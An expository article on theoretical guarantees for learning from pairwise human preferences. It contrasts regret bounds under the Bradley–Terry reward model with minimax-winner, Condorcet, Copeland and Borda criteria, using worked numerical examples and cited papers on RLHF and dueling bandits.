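# Regret bounds and approximate minimax winners: two kinds of guarantee for learning from human preferences

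## Comparisons, preference models and the two kinds of guarantee

In learning from human preferences, a branch of machine learning, an algorithm learns how to act from pairwise comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two options. Developers of language models use it under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It also suits web search, where a user's behaviour can show which of two rankings served them better. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) notes that feedback from search users is considerably more reliable as a relative comparison than as an absolute label. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) points to many applications in which quality is hard or impossible to measure on a numerical scale.

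An algorithm that learns from human preferences returns a rule for acting, and two kinds of theorem can show that the rule is good. A regret bound limits how far the rule's average reward can fall below that of the best rule. A minimax-winner bound limits how often people would prefer the choices of any competing rule to those of the algorithm's rule. The two kinds of theorem rest on different models of people's preferences.

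### From one comparison to a contest between policies

Each data point is one labelled comparison. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), a prompt x is drawn from a distribution, a reference language model writes two responses, and a judge picks one. The preferred response is labelled a₊ and the other a₋, and the comparison is recorded as the triple (x, a₊, a₋). The record doesn't include a score or any other measure of how much better the preferred response was.

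The general term for x is context. In web search, the context might be a query and some facts about the user. A policy π maps a context to a response. If the policy is randomised, π(a | x) is the probability that it gives response a in context x. A language model that samples its answers is a randomised policy.

Labels are random too, since two judges may disagree and one judge may answer differently on another day. Write P(a ≻ b | x) for the probability that a judge prefers a to b in context x. The theory mostly uses a rescaled version, the preference function:

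ℓ(x, a, b) = 2 · P(a ≻ b | x) − 1

When the context is fixed, this shortens to ℓ(a, b). It runs from −1 (judges always prefer b) to 1 (judges always prefer a), and 0 is a tie. A preference of 60% becomes 0.2. The rescaling puts the tie at zero, so that exchanging the two responses only flips the sign:

ℓ(a, b) = −ℓ(b, a)

This property, called skew-symmetry, holds because exactly one of the two responses wins each comparison, so their probabilities of winning add up to one. This assumes that the order of presentation makes no difference or that the experimenter shuffles it. To handle draws, Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe giving each response half a point. Any response compared with itself scores 0.

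Policies can meet in the same way. Draw a context, let each policy respond, look up the preference function, and average:

ℓ(π, π′) = the average of ℓ(x, a, b), with x drawn from the contexts, a from π and b from π′

Dudík and colleagues treat each policy as a "meta-action" and the average as the expected result of a duel between two of them. The average is also skew-symmetric, but it hides differences between prompts. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of prompt, and judges prefer π's response to π′'s 90% of the time on one kind and 40% on the other. The preference function is 0.8 on the first kind and −0.2 on the second, so the average is 0.3. π therefore wins 65% of comparisons overall, even though it loses most comparisons on half of the prompts.

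### Preferences with a reward behind them

Much of the theory of RLHF adds an assumption about where these probabilities come from. Each response has an unknown reward r(x, a), a single number, and the chance that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. In the Bradley–Terry model the dependence is logistic:

P(a ≻ b | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, a) − r(x, b)]))

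If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the response with the higher reward about a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it about 88%. The logistic curve is one of several options, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues also describe work that uses a straight line instead. Because the formula uses only differences in reward, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change any preference, so the zero point of the reward scale can't be determined from any number of comparisons.

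The model is appealing partly because it is convenient to fit. Finding the rewards that make the observed labels most probable amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the model deliberately minimal and says it does not imply that human values are literally scalar.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons, so the probabilities for A against B and B against C fix the probability for A against C exactly. If judges prefer A to B with probability 0.6, the odds are 3 to 2, and if they prefer B to C with probability 0.7, the odds are 7 to 3. The odds of A against C must then be 7 to 2, a probability of about 0.78. An observed 0.65 would contradict the model, even though it leaves the order A, B, C intact.

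### Preferences without one

A general preference model drops the reward and keeps only skew-symmetry. Each pair of responses may have any probability whatever, regardless of the other pairs. That permits cycles, and cycles arise from quite ordinary opinions. Take three people who each rank three responses:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A | B | C |
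| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | C | A | B |

Person 1 ranks three options in the order A, B, C, person 2 ranks them B, C, A, and person 3 ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent. A judge drawn at random from the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A with probability 2/3 each. The Marquis de Condorcet described this effect in the eighteenth century.

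A less even cycle will serve as the running example from here on. There is one context and three responses:

- judges prefer A to B with probability 0.6;
- judges prefer B to C with probability 0.7;
- judges prefer C to A with probability 0.9.

No reward can produce these numbers. The first line requires A to have a higher reward than B, the second requires B to have a higher reward than C, and the third requires C to have a higher reward than A. Replacing the logistic curve with another increasing curve does not help, because it would impose the same ordering. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, state that a utility that orders the options by majority preference exists if and only if, whenever judges prefer A to B and B to C with probability at least one half, they also prefer A to C with probability at least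 one half. The condition fails here because judges prefer A to C with probability 0.1. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a paper on the consistency of preference learning, likewise concludes that no scalar reward model can perfectly capture cyclic preferences, and treats Bradley–Terry as an assumption that may be wrong about the data.

The running example also differs from the three-person cycle in that no population of people with consistent rankings could have produced it. Hess, Daly and Batley (2018), in *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation*, give a test for whether a mixture of rankings could produce a set of choice probabilities. For any three options, P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) + P(C ≻ A) must lie between 1 and 2, because any single ranking agrees with at least one and at most two of those preferences. The three-person cycle sums to exactly 2, but the running example sums to 2.2.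 If each judge has a fixed answer to each of the three questions, at least a fifth of the judges must have circular preferences, because the sum is an average over judges in which a circular judge counts for at most 3 and any other judge for at most 2.

Some language models do make intransitive choices. Song and colleagues gave 20 openly available models pairs of gambles from earlier experiments in which people had chosen intransitively, and recorded the probability each model assigned to each option. Many of the models violated transitivity substantially and systematically. The study included no closed commercial systems and no model larger than 70 billion parameters, so it doesn't establish how the strongest current models behave. The results still matter for preference data, because developers now get some of their labels from AI judges as well as from people.

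### The preference game

Without a reward there is no scale on which to call one response best. Game theory supplies another way to proceed. A zero-sum game has two players who each choose a move without seeing the other's, and whatever one gains the other loses, so a single number per pair of moves describes the whole game. A preference function is already such a table of numbers. Let one player choose a response a, the other a response b, and let the second pay ℓ(a, b) to the first. For the running example the payments to the player who chooses the row are:

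| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| **B** | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| **C** | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0 |

Skew-symmetry makes the game fair, in that neither seat at the table has an advantage.

A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each move. In this game, every response loses to another: C beats A by 0.8, A beats B by 0.2, and B beats C by 0.4. A player who must commit to one response does best with B, but still loses 0.2 to an opponent who knows the choice. Suppose instead that the player chooses each response with probability 1/3, and the opponent knows the probabilities but not which response was drawn. On average, the mixture gains 0.2 against A, loses about 0.07 against B, and loses about 0.13 against C. Mixing therefore reduces the worst-case loss from 0.2 to about 0.13. When the moves are responses, a mixed strategy is a randomised policy.

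Von Neumann's minimax theorem, from 1928, concerns the order of moves. Normally it is a disadvantage to go first. With fixed moves in the game above, a row player who commits first can secure no more than −0.2, while one who replies to the other's commitment can always get at least 0.2. The theorem states that in any zero-sum game with finitely many moves this difference vanishes once players may use mixed strategies:

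max over π of min over π′ of ℓ(π, π′) = min over π′ of max over π of ℓ(π, π′)

The common number is the value of the game. In a preference game the value must be zero, because the game is the same for both players and neither has an advantage. So some randomised policy beats or ties every competitor, even when preferences are cyclic. Such a policy is a minimax winner, which Dudík and colleagues call a von Neumann winner. The same reasoning applies when the players choose policies from a finite class and payoffs are averaged over contexts.

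### Two inequalities

Let π̂ be the policy that an algorithm has learned from its comparisons, and let ε be a small number. The first kind of guarantee needs a reward. Write J(π) for the average reward of policy π, over contexts and over the policy's own randomness. The guarantee is then

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε

where π* is a comparator, a policy that the theorem names as the standard. Often it is the policy with the highest reward, though Huang and colleagues let it be any policy of interest. In plain words: on average, the learned policy earns at most ε less reward than π* does. The left side is the regret of π̂ against π*. For algorithms that go on learning while they act, theorists add up the shortfalls of successive policies, as *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) does under the Bradley–Terry model, with a separate analysis for general preferences.

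The second kind of guarantee uses only the preference function:

max over π′ of ℓ(π′, π̂) ≤ ε

Here π′ ranges over a competitor class, the set of policies that π̂ is compared with. If the inequality holds, judges prefer no competitor to the learned policy by a margin of more than ε, so no competitor wins more than a share (1 + ε)/2 of comparisons against it, which is 55% for ε = 0.1. The inequality has no single π*, because the maximum is attained by whichever competitor does best against π̂, and that competitor may be different for a different π̂. In the running example, always answering B meets the inequality with ε = 0.2, where the strongest opponent is A, and the equal mixture meets it with ε of about 0.13, where the strongest opponent is C. Neither policy has a defined regret in this example, because there is no reward to average.

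Papers differ by a factor of two in how they report the second number. Dudík and colleagues use the form above. Huang and colleagues bound the duality gap, which is the best payoff any policy can get against π̂ minus the worst payoff π̂ can get. By skew-symmetry, the worst payoff of π̂ is the negative of the best payoff against it, so the gap is exactly twice the margin. A duality gap of 0.2 is therefore the same guarantee as a margin of 0.1, and no competitor wins more than 55% of comparisons against π̂. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses the same symmetry to turn a shortfall of ε for one player into a duality gap of at most 2ε.

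Since π̂ depends on a random sample of comparisons, a theorem of either kind usually guarantees its inequality with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ chosen in advance, and gives no guarantee for the remaining runs.

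## Regret against the best policy when preferences come from a reward

Theorists use the reward shortfall J(π*) − J(π) of a policy π against a comparator π* in two ways. They either sum it over every policy the algorithm tries while learning or measure it only for the policy the algorithm finally returns.

### Regret during learning and after it

An online algorithm asks for comparisons as it goes. In round t it chooses two policies, π_t and π′_t, shows a judge one response from each, and uses the label to choose better policies later. Its cumulative regret over T rounds adds up the shortfalls. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, average over the two policies in each round:

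R(T) = sum over t = 1, …, T of ½ · [J(π*) − J(π_t)] + ½ · [J(π*) − J(π′_t)]

Here π* is the policy with the highest reward. This measure suits a search engine, whose users see the poor results it tries out. A developer who trains a model before releasing it cares more about output suboptimality, which is J(π*) − J(π̂) for the one policy π̂ the algorithm returns.

A bound on the first measure gives a bound on the second by averaging. Suppose R(T) is at most c√T for some constant c. A policy can be built that, for each prompt, picks one of the policies from the T rounds uniformly at random and responds as that policy would. Its average reward is the mean of their average rewards, so its shortfall is exactly R(T)/T, which is at most c/√T. So (c/ε)² rounds are enough to bring the shortfall down to ε. If c is 1, 10,000 rounds are enough for a shortfall of 0.01.

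The averaging step does not show how good the last policy is. A total regret of 100 over those 10,000 rounds is compatible with a final policy whose shortfall is 5, since that policy adds only 5 to the sum. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues therefore analyse two variants of one algorithm. Both assume a reward that is linear in d known features, and both draw a random reward from a bell curve in each round and find a good policy for it. In the first variant, the curve is centred on the current estimate of the reward, and the cumulative regret is at most of order √(κ d³ T log(dT/δ)³), where κ measures how flat the logistic curve becomes. In the second, the curve is centred on zero, so the algorithm tries policies for what it can learn from them. It may run poor policies throughout training, and its cumulative regret may grow in proportion to T, but the policy it returns has a shortfall of order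 √(κ d³ log(dT/δ)³ / T). Schlaginhaufen and colleagues say it is an open question whether one algorithm can achieve both guarantees.

The comparator also varies between papers. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) counts only the first policy in each round and evaluates it by its reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, their rewards differ by 1, and the penalty has weight 1. The best policy under this objective gives the better response only 73% of the time, so an algorithm with zero regret against it still gets about 0.27 less reward on average than one that always gives the better response.

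### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Most preference data for language models is offline, meaning it was collected before training began. Huang and colleagues prove a regret bound for this setting. Their data consists of n comparisons, each between two responses generated by a reference policy π_ref. The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a true reward r* between 0 and R_max, where R_max ≥ 1.

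The difficulty is that π̂ may favour responses that π_ref rarely wrote. The proof measures this with a coverage coefficient:

C(π) = the average of π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x), with a drawn from π

The reference policy has C = 1. A policy has C = 50 if it always gives a response that π_ref gives one time in fifty. A large coefficient means the data contains few examples of the policy's responses.

Their algorithm, χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), looks for a policy with high reward and a small penalty for leaving π_ref. The penalty is β times the sum of two terms. The first, D_χ²(π), equals (C(π) − 1)/2. The second, D_KL(π), is the average logarithm of the same ratio of probabilities. For any reward r, the policy that maximises reward minus penalty satisfies

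r(x, a) = β · φ(π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)) + Z(x), where φ(z) = z + log z

The term Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. Each policy therefore implies a reward, up to a shift for each prompt, and the algorithm can search over policies without training a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method, works the same way with φ(z) = log z, which corresponds to the KL penalty alone.

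χPO picks from a class Π the policy π̂ whose implied reward r̂ makes the observed labels most probable. A standard theorem on maximum likelihood shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted label probabilities are close to the true ones. Their average squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class.

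The proof then turns an error in probabilities into an error in rewards. This step is expensive, because the logistic curve is almost flat at large reward differences and a small error in probability can hide a large error in reward. Let s² be the average squared error in the fitted reward differences r̂(x, a) − r̂(x, b), for pairs drawn from π_ref and with the differences clipped at ±2R_max. The result is

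s² ≤ 128 · R_max² · e^(4R_max) · log(|Π|/δ) / n

### From the data to other policies

So far the reward is accurate only on responses like those in the data. To find its error on another policy π, reweight the data by π/π_ref. The average squared weight is C(π), so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

average error of r̂ on π ≤ (2V_max / R_max) · s · √C(π)

V_max, which is at least R_max, bounds how much the implied rewards of two responses can differ under any policy in Π. It appears here because the fit controls only the clipped differences, while the policy depends on the unclipped ones.

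The last step uses the fact that π̂ maximises the penalised objective when r̂ is the reward. The comparator π* therefore can't score higher on it. Rearranging this, with all rewards measured relative to the average under π_ref so that shifts cancel, gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ error on π* + β · [D_χ²(π*) + D_KL(π*)] + error on π̂ − β · D_χ²(π̂)

The first two terms involve only the comparator. The third, the error on π̂, can become large through overoptimisation, where optimisation pushes π̂ towards responses whose reward r̂ overestimates, often ones that the data barely covers. But this error grows like the square root of C(π̂), while the last term subtracts an amount proportional to C(π̂). If we write the error as k√C(π̂), with k = 2V_max s/R_max, then k√C(π̂) − βC(π̂)/2 is never more than k²/(2β), however far π̂ moves from the data. The KL penalty can't bound the error in this way, because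 it grows only like the logarithm of the ratio, which is slower than the square root.

A larger β makes this remainder smaller but raises the penalty on the comparator. Balancing the two gives β = 16 · V_max · e^(2R_max) · √(2 log(|Π|/δ) / (n · C(π*))), and the final bound, Theorem 3.1 with the constant from its appendix, is

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 68 · V_max · e^(2R_max) · √( C(π*) · log(|Π|/δ) / n )

The appendix has two slips that affect the constant. The printed theorem has 32 in β instead of 16, which does not give 68. The proof also uses D_KL ≤ D_χ², but the general inequality is D_KL ≤ 2D_χ². With both corrected, the constant is 67.9, so the stated bound holds.

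The bound shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. It depends on the size of the policy class only through its logarithm. The bound is useful for showing how the required number of comparisons changes with each quantity, but the absolute numbers are far too large for planning. With R_max = 1, V_max = 2, C(π*) = 10 and log(|Π|/δ) = 20 (about 24 million candidate policies at δ = 0.05), guaranteeing a regret of 0.1 takes about 20 billion comparisons.

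### Covering one policy is enough

Only the comparator's coefficient appears in the bound. This property is called single-policy coverage, and it means that π̂ competes with any policy the data covers well, even if the data doesn't cover other policies in Π at all. For DPO and other methods without a strong enough penalty, the data requirement grows with the largest coefficient of any policy in Π.

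Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and four responses. The reference policy gives a₀ half the time, a₁ and a₂ with probability 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of comparisons, and a₃ otherwise. The true reward is 1 for a₁, 0.5 for a₀ and 0 for the other two. A second reward function swaps the rewards of a₁ and a₂. For large n, the probability that neither a₁ nor a₂ appears in the data is about 13.5%. The two reward functions then can't be distinguished from the data, and the fitted one may be wrong.

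In that unlucky case, with n = 100 and β = 0.1, the formulas imply that DPO gives the worthless response a₂ about 60% of the time and has a regret of 0.30 against a₀. χPO gives a₀ about 93% of the time, and its regret is 0.03. A heavier penalty helps DPO, but its regret is still about 0.08 at the best β. Neither method can be expected to match a₁. For a₁, C is 2n, so the n under the square root cancels and the guarantee never improves with more data, whereas for a₀, C is 2 and the guarantee improves at the usual rate. A regret bound of this kind therefore means little unless the reader knows which comparator it uses and how well the data covers that comparator.

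Huang and colleagues also compared χPO and DPO on a summarisation task, using a model with one billion parameters. With GPT-4o as the judge, β = 0.05 and one pass through the data, χPO's summaries beat the baseline's 56.5% of the time and DPO's did so 55.8% of the time. With β = 0.005 and four passes, the win rates were 51.6% for χPO and 0.5% for DPO. These results support the account of overoptimisation, although they measure win rates and not the true reward of a summary, which nobody can observe.

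### What the bound assumes

The proof needs five conditions, beyond independent labels and prompts from the same distribution that the policy will meet.

- A reward exists, so that a single number for each response accounts for all the preferences.
- The link function, the curve from reward differences to probabilities, is known and is the logistic one. If judges follow another curve, the fit converts their labels into the wrong rewards.
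- The class Π contains the policy that maximises the true reward minus the penalty. This is equivalent to the fitted rewards including the true reward, up to a shift for each prompt.
- Rewards lie in a known range R_max, and implied reward differences stay below V_max. The algorithm itself uses R_max to clip them.
- The reference policy covers the comparator, so C(π*) is small compared with n.

The best β also depends on C(π*), which is unknown if the comparator is the best policy and we don't know which policy that is. A β chosen without C(π*) still works for all comparators at once, but the bound then contains C(π*) instead of its square root. If C(π*) is 100, this makes the guarantee ten times weaker.

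If the first two conditions fail, more data won't fix the problem, and π̂ may converge to a policy that is optimal for a reward function that doesn't represent anyone's preferences.

### The cost of a wide reward range

The factor e^(2R_max) multiplies the regret, so its square multiplies the number of comparisons needed for a given regret.

| R_max | Chance that the best response beats the worst | Factor in the regret, e^(2R_max) | Factor in the data, e^(4R_max) |
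|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.4 | 55 |
| 2 | 88% | 55 | 2,981 |
| 3 | 95% | 403 | 163,000 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 22,026 | 485 million |

A range of 5 means that judges pick the best response over the worst 99.3% of the time. This is not extreme, since they might do so when one answer to a sum is right and the other is wrong. But increasing the range from 1 to 5 multiplies the required data by about 8.9 million, not counting any change in V_max.

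Part of this loss comes from the method of proof. At a reward difference of 5, the slope of the logistic curve is about 1/150, so a proof based on the slope would lose a factor of roughly 150, where this one loses 22,026. In the bounds of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, κ is the inverse of the smallest slope. For differences of up to 5, κ is about 150, and their regret bound depends on its square root, about 12. Their setting is online and their reward is linear, so the two bounds can't be compared directly, but both still grow exponentially with the range of the reward.

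Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that an online algorithm can avoid the exponential dependence, which Huang and colleagues call an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model. They trace the problem to comparing responses with much worse ones. Suppose two responses have rewards of 5 and 4, and the algorithm compares each with a response of reward 0. The two win 99.3% and 98.2% of the time, and separating those rates by two standard errors takes about 760 comparisons for each response. If the algorithm compares the two directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and fewer than 20 comparisons are enough.

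The paper's algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore improves the opponent in stages, starting with the reference policy. In each stage, it learns a policy that beats the current opponent nearly as often as the best policy would, and that policy becomes the next opponent. The number of stages is R_max, rounded up. Each stage can gain a constant amount of reward while the opponent is weak. Once the opponent is good enough that a response's reward is at most 1 above the opponent's, that response's reward shortfall is at most 20R_max times its shortfall in win probability, which removes the exponential factor. Reaching a shortfall of ε takes on the order of d · R_max⁷ · log(|ℛ|/δ) / ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, where |ℛ| is the number of candidate rewards. For R_max = 5, R_max⁷ is 78,125.

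The main theorem of Chen and colleagues assumes that preference probabilities are linear in d known features, and an appendix extends it to broader classes. More importantly, the algorithm must collect new comparisons against opponents it chooses. An offline algorithm can only use pairs already sampled from π_ref, so the result does not remove the factor in Theorem 3.1 for offline learning. The gains in their experiments with an eight-billion-parameter model were small. After three rounds of training, a simplified SE-POPO won 73.3% of comparisons on held-out prompts, against 72.4% for repeated DPO.

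One of their side experiments shows the weak-opponent problem more clearly. They trained DPO with the second response drawn from either the current policy or the initial one. After two rounds, both versions beat the base model about 87% of the time, but their average scores under a reward model were −3.35 and −4.09. By then, the win rate against a weak opponent barely reflected differences in reward.

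In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) give a regret bound for online learning with general classes of reward functions that avoids the unfavourable dependence on κ. They conclude that learning from preferences can be as statistically efficient as observing rewards directly.

### Reading a regret of 0.1

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward between two responses is the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers the first to the second. A response with 0.1 less reward than its rival loses 52.5% of their comparisons. The unit of reward depends on the link function and on how consistent the judges are. If the judges became more consistent, so that all their log-odds doubled, every regret would also double, even though the responses had not changed.

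A policy's regret is an average of such differences, so different patterns of shortfall can produce the same regret. A policy that falls 0.1 short on every prompt has a regret of 0.1, and the best policy beats it 52.5% of the time. A policy that falls 5 short on 2% of prompts and matches the best policy on the rest also has a regret of 0.1, but the best policy beats it only 51% of the time. A policy can even win most comparisons with another policy and have higher regret. If its reward is 0.1 higher on 98% of prompts and 5 lower on the other 2%, it wins 51.5% of comparisons but has a slightly lower average reward.

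J assigns one number to each policy, so it ranks every pair of policies, and shortfalls can be added. A regret of 0.1 in each of 1,000 rounds totals 100, and the average regret over all prompts follows from the averages on each kind of prompt. Differences between policies can also be added. If π̂ is within 0.1 of π*, and π* earns 0.5 more than some third policy, then π̂ earns at least 0.4 more than that policy, even if nobody ever compared the two.

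All of these readings assume that preferences come from a reward. In the running example, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are 0.41, 0.85 and 2.20. If these were differences between rewards, they would sum to zero around the cycle, but they sum to 3.45. Each pair still has log-odds, but they aren't differences between the values of two responses, so they can't be added across comparisons or averaged into a J that ranks policies.

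An algorithm that assumes the Bradley–Terry model will still return rewards for this example. If all three pairs are equally common in a large dataset, maximum likelihood gives A a reward of 0, B about 0.55 and C about 0.69. Always answering C then has zero regret under the fitted reward, even though judges prefer B to C 70% of the time. One can still add up the margin by which a chosen opponent beats the policy, over rounds or prompts, but the total depends on the opponent. In each round, a policy that always answers B loses to A by 0.2 and beats C by 0.4.

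## Best decisions defined by comparisons alone

A regret bound needs a comparator, which can be defined without a reward. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's votes into one decision, offers several ways to pick a best option from the preference probabilities alone. Theorists have analyzed three of them for dueling bandits, an online problem in which a learner picks two of K options in each round and sees only which one a judge prefers. The options may be responses, search rankers or policies. In the basic version, the probabilities P(a ≻ b) stay fixed from round to round.

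### The option that beats every other

A Condorcet winner is an option a* with P(a* ≻ b) > 1/2 for every other option b. If preferences come from a reward and one response has the highest reward, that response is the Condorcet winner. Regret against a* uses the gap, which is half the preference function:

Δ(a, b) = P(a ≻ b) − 1/2

If the learner picks a_t and a′_t in round t, Busa-Fekete and colleagues give the usual regret for that round as

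r_t = ½ · Δ(a*, a_t) + ½ · Δ(a*, a′_t)

The regret in a round is zero only if both choices are a*. If regret averages 0.05 over all rounds, judges prefer a* to one of the learner's past choices, picked at random, 55% of the time.

When there is a Condorcet winner, this regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. For example, if a rival loses to a* 60% of the time, the gap Δ is 0.1, and the chance that the rival wins at least half of n comparisons with a* is at most e^(−2nΔ²). About 690 comparisons reduce this chance to one in a million. Each adds 0.05 to the regret, for a total of about 35. In a run of a million rounds, such a rare mistake adds less than 1 to the expected regret. A run a thousand times longer needs only 50% more comparisons. In general, telling a rival from a* takes on the order of log T/Δ² comparisons, each adding regret proportional to Δ, so the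 regret from each rival is on the order of log T/Δ.

Early algorithms needed extra assumptions to find a* with low regret. Interleaved Filter has expected regret of order K log T/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between a* and a rival, but its analysis assumes a consistent ranking of all the options, with conditions on how the gaps grow along the ranking. The algorithm in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2013), RUCB, assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists. For every pair, it keeps an optimistic estimate of each option's chance of winning. It picks a candidate that could still beat every other option and compares it with the opponent that has the best optimistic chance against it. Once the data rules out every opponent that might beat the candidate, RUCB compares the candidate with itself, which adds no regret if the candidate is a*.

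RUCB's regret is of order K² + K log T, with constants that depend on the gaps. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) claims the first bound under the Condorcet assumption that avoids both the quadratic dependence on K and a factor of 1/Δ². These bounds become useless as the smallest gap approaches zero. A bound that holds for any gaps must grow faster. Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021) give the best possible rate as √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*.

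### Strong and weak regret

The formula above charges the learner for both options. Hilgendorf (2018), in *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments*, calls this strong regret and contrasts it with weak regret, which charges only for the better of the two:

weak regret in round t = the smaller of Δ(a*, a_t) and Δ(a*, a′_t)

Suppose a* beats c 80% of the time and the learner compares a* with c. The gaps are 0 and 0.3, so the strong regret is 0.15 and the weak regret is 0. Busa-Fekete and colleagues instead use "strong regret" for the larger gap, here 0.3. The larger gap is never more than twice the average, so the two versions of strong regret grow at the same rate.

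A learner that keeps a* in one position can test rivals in the other without adding weak regret, but every such test adds strong regret. A bound on weak regret therefore need not grow with T, and Hilgendorf cites a 2017 proof by Chen and Frazier of a constant bound when a Condorcet winner exists. Weak regret suits a service that shows both options and lets the user ignore the worse one, while strong regret suits a search engine that mixes two rankings into one page, because the worse ranking lowers the quality of part of the page.

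### How often a Condorcet winner exists

All of these bounds require a Condorcet winner, and Dudík and colleagues tested how often a set of search rankers has one. They repeatedly drew random subsets of different sizes from 136 rankers that come with a Microsoft dataset for learning to rank web pages, and built a preference matrix for each subset.

The preferences came from simulated users. For each pair of rankers, Probabilistic Interleave merged their result lists into one, and a click model generated the clicks that determined which ranker won. Zoghi and co-workers had earlier used a model of an idealised user who carefully examines every document. Dudík and colleagues replaced it with a model of someone looking for general information on a broad topic, which they considered more realistic.

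The proportion of matrices with a Condorcet winner dropped rapidly as the number of rankers grew. Some drop is expected, because each new ranker is another opponent the winner has to beat. If a fair coin toss decided which ranker in each pair was better, the chance of a Condorcet winner among K rankers would be K/2^(K−1), which is 75% for three rankers, 31% for five and 2% for ten. Comparisons between real rankers are more orderly than coin tosses, but evidently not orderly enough to make it safe to assume that a Condorcet winner exists.

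The cycles were small, however. Dudík and colleagues also computed the minimax winner, the randomised choice that beats or ties every option, for more than a million of these matrices. It never chose among more than five rankers. It used one or three in the vast majority of cases and five in fewer than 0.03%. If it uses only one ranker, that ranker is a Condorcet winner unless there is a tie, and if it uses three, the top rankers typically form a cycle.

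The experiment used one dataset and simulated clicks, so Condorcet winners may disappear at a different rate for other kinds of options. Dudík and colleagues argue that the assumption that a Condorcet winner exists is even less realistic for large and varied classes of policies, but they didn't measure this.

An algorithm that assumes a Condorcet winner exists can fail badly when there is none. In *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015) ran RUCB on a problem with five search rankers and no Condorcet winner. RUCB's regret, measured against the ranker that beats the most others, grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

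### Two scores that always give a winner

The measure in that experiment was based on the Copeland score, the number of options that an option beats:

Cpld(a) = the number of options b with P(a ≻ b) > 1/2

A Copeland winner is an option with the highest score. Dividing by K − 1 gives the normalised score cpld(a), and Zoghi and colleagues define the regret of a round as

2 · cpld(a*) − cpld(a_t) − cpld(a′_t)

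where a* is now a Copeland winner.

The Borda score also takes account of how often an option wins. It is the probability of beating an opponent drawn uniformly at random from the other options:

B(a) = (1/(K − 1)) · sum over b ≠ a of P(a ≻ b)

The Borda winner a* is the option with the highest Borda score B. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) defines the regret of comparing a_t and a′_t in round t as B(a*) − ½ · [B(a_t) + B(a′_t)].

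For the running example, in which judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 70% and C to A 90%, the scores are:

| | Beats | Copeland score | Borda score | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | B | 1 | 0.35 | −0.20 |
| **B** | C | 1 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| **C** | A | 1 | 0.60 | 0.13 |

A response's mean margin is the average of its preference function values against all three responses, including the zero against itself. The mean margin always ranks options in the same order as the Borda score.

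There is no Condorcet winner here, since every response loses to another. All three tie under Copeland, so every policy has zero Copeland regret, and a bound on that regret can't distinguish between policies. C is the Borda winner, so always answering B has a Borda regret of 0.05 per round, and always answering A has 0.25. The Bradley–Terry fit also gave C the highest reward, even though C loses to B.

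When a Condorcet winner exists, it is always the only Copeland winner, because it beats all K − 1 other options. But it may not be the Borda winner. Suppose judges prefer option A to B 51% of the time, A to C 51% of the time, and B to C 99% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner, with a Borda score of 0.51, but B has a higher Borda score, 0.74, because its large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

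### Learning a Copeland winner

Zoghi and colleagues give two algorithms for Copeland regret. One of them, Scalable Copeland Bandits, draws a random opponent for an option, repeats the comparison until it is clear which is better, and records a 1 if the option is better and a 0 if it is not. The average of these records estimates the option's normalised Copeland score, so the task becomes an ordinary bandit problem with numerical rewards. The algorithm's regret is of order K(L + log K) log T/Δ², where L is the number of options that beat a Copeland winner and Δ is the smallest gap between any two options.

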